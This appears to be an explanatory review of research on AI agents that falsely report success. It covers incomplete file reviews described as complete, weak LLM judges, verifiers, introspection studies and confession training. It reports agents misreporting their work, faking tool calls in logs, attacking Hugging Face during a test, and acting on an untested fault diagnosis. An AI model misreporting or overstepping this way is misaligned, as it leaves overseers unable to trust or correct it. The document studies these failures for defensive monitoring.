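The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and 80% of the reports on those runs were misleading. Even if all 366 complete reviews had been reported as complete, more than half of the reports claiming a complete review would have been false. The agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, but their readers would know that someone still had to check the remaining files.

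Agents opened more files when asked to share the work with helper agents, but they were no more honest about the files they hadn't opened. When a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of reports didn't disclose this, depending on the model.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers used only five kinds of review, which they made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed these reviews mainly by testing versions of Claude Opus, which could bias comparisons between companies. The central finding is still fairly strong, because it comes from records of which files each agent opened rather than a judgment about its intentions.

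The problem also extends to physical tasks. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot, and the simulator checked whether the world was in the required state when the agent ended the task. The models reliably completed the simpler of two tasks, but their success on the harder one varied, and they sometimes judged that they had succeeded when they had failed. This kind of error may prevent a retry, for example if a robot wrongly registers that it has put down a cup.

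### How far an outside check helps

A common way to monitor an agent is to have a second language model read the record of the agent's work and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges, with several sets of instructions. Guessing scores 50% on the measure Advani used, which is the same one used for SAFE's robot failure detectors, and no judge exceeded 65% on the customer-service tasks.

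The same confident wording that would mislead a customer misled the model judges. They tended to rate a false claim of success above an honest admission of failure, and giving them the full task specification hardly helped. Newer models may do better, since several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, were already old. But a judge that relies on the agent's account is not fully independent of the agent.

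A much simpler program, which learned word patterns from labelled examples, scored about 83% on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of those conversations would be false alarms. The program also needs new examples for each kind of business, and it misclassified roughly a fifth to a quarter of honest messages when they were rewritten in a confident style. It is useful for choosing which conversations to review, but staff should check the database to confirm what happened.

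*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) measured in a simulation how a verifier affects silent failures. The paper defines a silent failure as a wrong, outdated or unsupported result that the system returns without detecting a problem. In the simulation, tools such as an order database sometimes returned a plausible but wrong answer. Between 13.2% and 17.6% of results were silent failures without a verifier, compared with none when a verifier was used.

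The zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers wrote the 100 tasks, the faults and the rules the verifier used to recognise a correct result. A real verifier would often lack such information. When a live language model used the tools, the verifier raised the success rate from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run with 30 runs in each group. The study is good evidence that error messages alone don't reveal wrong answers, but weak evidence about how many a verifier would catch in a working business.

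*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a system in which a conventional program, rather than the language model, decides whether to report a failure. The program keeps a map of the available tools and finds the cheapest working route to the goal. For instance, if an email service fails, the program sends a text message instead. If no route exists, the program must report this, and only then does it consult the language model about a lesser goal. A fixed workflow failed silently in 3 of 19 scenarios, and the new system did so in none.

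Nineteen scenarios can't establish that silent failures are impossible. A system that failed silently one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 19 randomly chosen scenarios without a silent failure, and these weren't randomly chosen. The routing program also has to detect that a tool has failed. It handles a service that returns an error, but a service that accepts a message and never delivers it would still appear to work.

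Some claims in this field go far beyond their evidence. In *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, Liu (2026) argues that silent failures follow from a law of increasing disorder and are inevitable without outside controls, then proposes a product to provide those controls. He reports more than 40,000 trials, but that number doesn't make up for weak inferences. One of his main arguments is that the failures can't be programming errors because they recur under identical conditions. However, many programming errors also recur under identical conditions, as one did in both of Ariane 5's inertial units. He also reports that the failing part always described itself as working, but he was studying failures that produced no warning, so this is nearly true by definition.

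### What a model can detect about its own state

False reports might be easier to prevent if a model could observe what is happening inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic first published in October 2025, tests whether models can do this. Researchers add a pattern of numbers associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's internal activity. They tell the model that this may happen and ask whether it notices anything.

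Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept. Other models did so less often. A model that kept writing about capital letters could infer the injection from its own text, but Claude sometimes reported the injection before it had written any such text, so it must have used information inside the network. The researchers caution that it may still have invented the rest of its description.

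An experiment of this kind also has to include trials with no injection. If a model reports something unusual in 40 of 100 trials with an injection and in 40 of 100 without one, it is not detecting the injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore credits a model with detecting injections only if it reports them more often than it raises false alarms.

That study tested 500 concepts. The model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. The properties of the injected patterns accounted for about 44% of the variation in detection rates. So the model's self-monitoring works better for some internal changes than for others, much as a built-in test covers some faults and misses others. Nobody has a comparable list of which naturally occurring faults self-monitoring would cover.

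A model's report about itself can also depend on what it has just read. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen-32B while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. When they asked later, the model normally denied that anything had happened and detected only 0.3% of the injections. After it had read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

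The model had some information about the injection even when it denied that there had been one. The researchers estimated what the network would write if it stopped partway through its calculation, and found clear signs of detection in the middle layers that weakened in the last ones. An outside probe could therefore be more informative than the model's answer, because it can read the signal before it weakens.

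The reports also carried limited detail. If the nine possible concepts were equally likely, a perfect answer would provide about 3.2 bits of information. The model's answers provided 1.05 bits after it had read the document, up from 0.61.

A model with these results would make a poor alarm. Suppose it detects 39.9% of internal faults, raises a false alarm 0.6% of the time, and has a fault 0.1% of the time. An alarm would then mean about a 6% chance of a fault. Silence would reduce the chance only from 0.1% to about 0.06%, because the model misses most faults.

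Real faults may be even harder for an agent to detect than injected concepts, which are abrupt changes made from outside. When an agent misreads a file or invents a refund, nothing unusual may have happened inside it for it to detect.

### Confessions and stated reasoning

Training may not reward a model for disclosing relevant information it has. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the people and programs that grade agents' work may prefer a report of complete success to one that admits a gap. Another possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that the agents always did what they reported, and so never learned to distinguish the two. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

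In December 2025, OpenAI described a method of training a model to write a separate *confession* after its answer. The confession lists any instructions the model failed to follow, and training rewards it only for being honest. Admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has less incentive to hide it. The method changes only the incentive to disclose, so a confession will still omit mistakes the model didn't detect, such as misreading a file.

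OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce its o3 model's false claims by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came out after this, and 94% of these models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how the models would have behaved without it. The test also examined ordinary reports, so it doesn't show whether a separate confession would have revealed the gaps.

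Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator might look there for the cause of a mistake. This reasoning is *faithful* if it includes what led to the answer. Researchers can test this by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Smyth and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2025 that found explanations with such omissions.

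Models trained to reason at length don't necessarily check their actions more. One such model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, had the highest rate of false success in the customer-service conversations. Advani found that in these cases it tended to argue that an action should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that stated reasoning was less dependable for monitoring in its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

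### The arguments over requiring explanations

The best reason to require an explanation is that it can suggest where to look for the cause. Octopus's agent connected a camera failure with a conflict between library versions in seconds, and a technician could have checked the idea almost as quickly. Explanations from an agent also save engineers time. Writing a message for every fault an agent might describe would take them a great deal of time, and they would still leave some out.

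Knowing the kind of fault can also lead to a better repair. When Suresh Babu and Agrawal allowed only one recovery attempt, a system that classified the fault and chose a matching remedy completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for one that just tried again. The system classified faults with fixed rules, so this result supports the value of diagnosis but doesn't show that a language model's explanations are accurate. Turning off the system's detailed records did not change how many tasks it completed, but it would have left less evidence for investigating a failure.

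However, a fluent explanation can make an error more convincing. "The gears have sheared" sounds like the result of an inspection, even when the only evidence is that a joint is hot. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which an assertive tone made answers seem more factual, and other work in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people without a matching improvement in accuracy. A person who accepts the explanation may stop looking for the real fault. Explanations can also mislead the agent itself, as on Octopus, where the agent relied on its own earlier ones.

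A supporter of explanations could fairly reply that human technicians also guess wrongly, and that nobody wants them to keep quiet until they are certain. But a technician who suspects sheared gears can open the joint and look. The agent could not check its guess this way, and it acted on it.

The supporter could also argue that a wrong explanation is often better than none because it can be tested. If the gears really have sheared, the motor may turn without moving the arm, and the camera could show this. This argument seems right when someone has time to run the test before acting. The dispute is then mostly about which actions an untested explanation should justify. It can reasonably prompt an inspection, but it shouldn't be enough to declare a machine healthy or retire it permanently.

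### Records and tests that don't depend on the agent

To check an agent's account, people need a record that the agent didn't write. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bases its advice on agents that help run instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. It says that an agent's statement that it has finished must not replace the record of what the equipment did, and that the software should log every command, its settings and its result in a searchable form.

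The record also helps when an agent receives no answer to a command. If the agent tells a motor to move 5 millimetres and the connection fails, the motor may or may not have moved, and repeating the command could move it 10 millimetres in total. Du and colleagues therefore want the agent to check the record before it tries again. For the same reason, it shouldn't report that it has cancelled an operation until the equipment confirms this.

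An agent may be able to alter a log that it can write to. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in 2026. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The log is therefore safer in a separate system. Du and colleagues recommend a gateway between the agent and the instruments, which can log the agent's commands and block unauthorized ones. They also want physical limits built into the equipment or its control software, because the agent may not follow written instructions. Their recommendations come from experience, not a controlled comparison, so they don't show how many accidents these measures would prevent.

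A test after each repair should measure the result that people care about. Octopus's faulty camera library had passed the installation checks, and only an attempt to take a picture revealed the problem. A picture of the right size and format could still be entirely black, so the test needs to check the picture's content. After limiting the elbow's force, the agent could have let the joint cool, measured its temperature under a light load and relaxed the limit if the reading stayed normal. That test could have given it a reason to withdraw its diagnosis instead of extending it.

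Octopus's developers propose four changes, none of which they had made when they reported the episode. The agent should give direct observations priority over its earlier summaries. It should cite the reading that supports each claim about a fault, and the claim should expire unless new evidence confirms it. A person should have to approve any irreversible decision. Under these rules, the temperature signal would still have justified resting the elbow. But the agent would have had no reading to cite for the fractures, and the arm would have stayed available until someone agreed to lock it.
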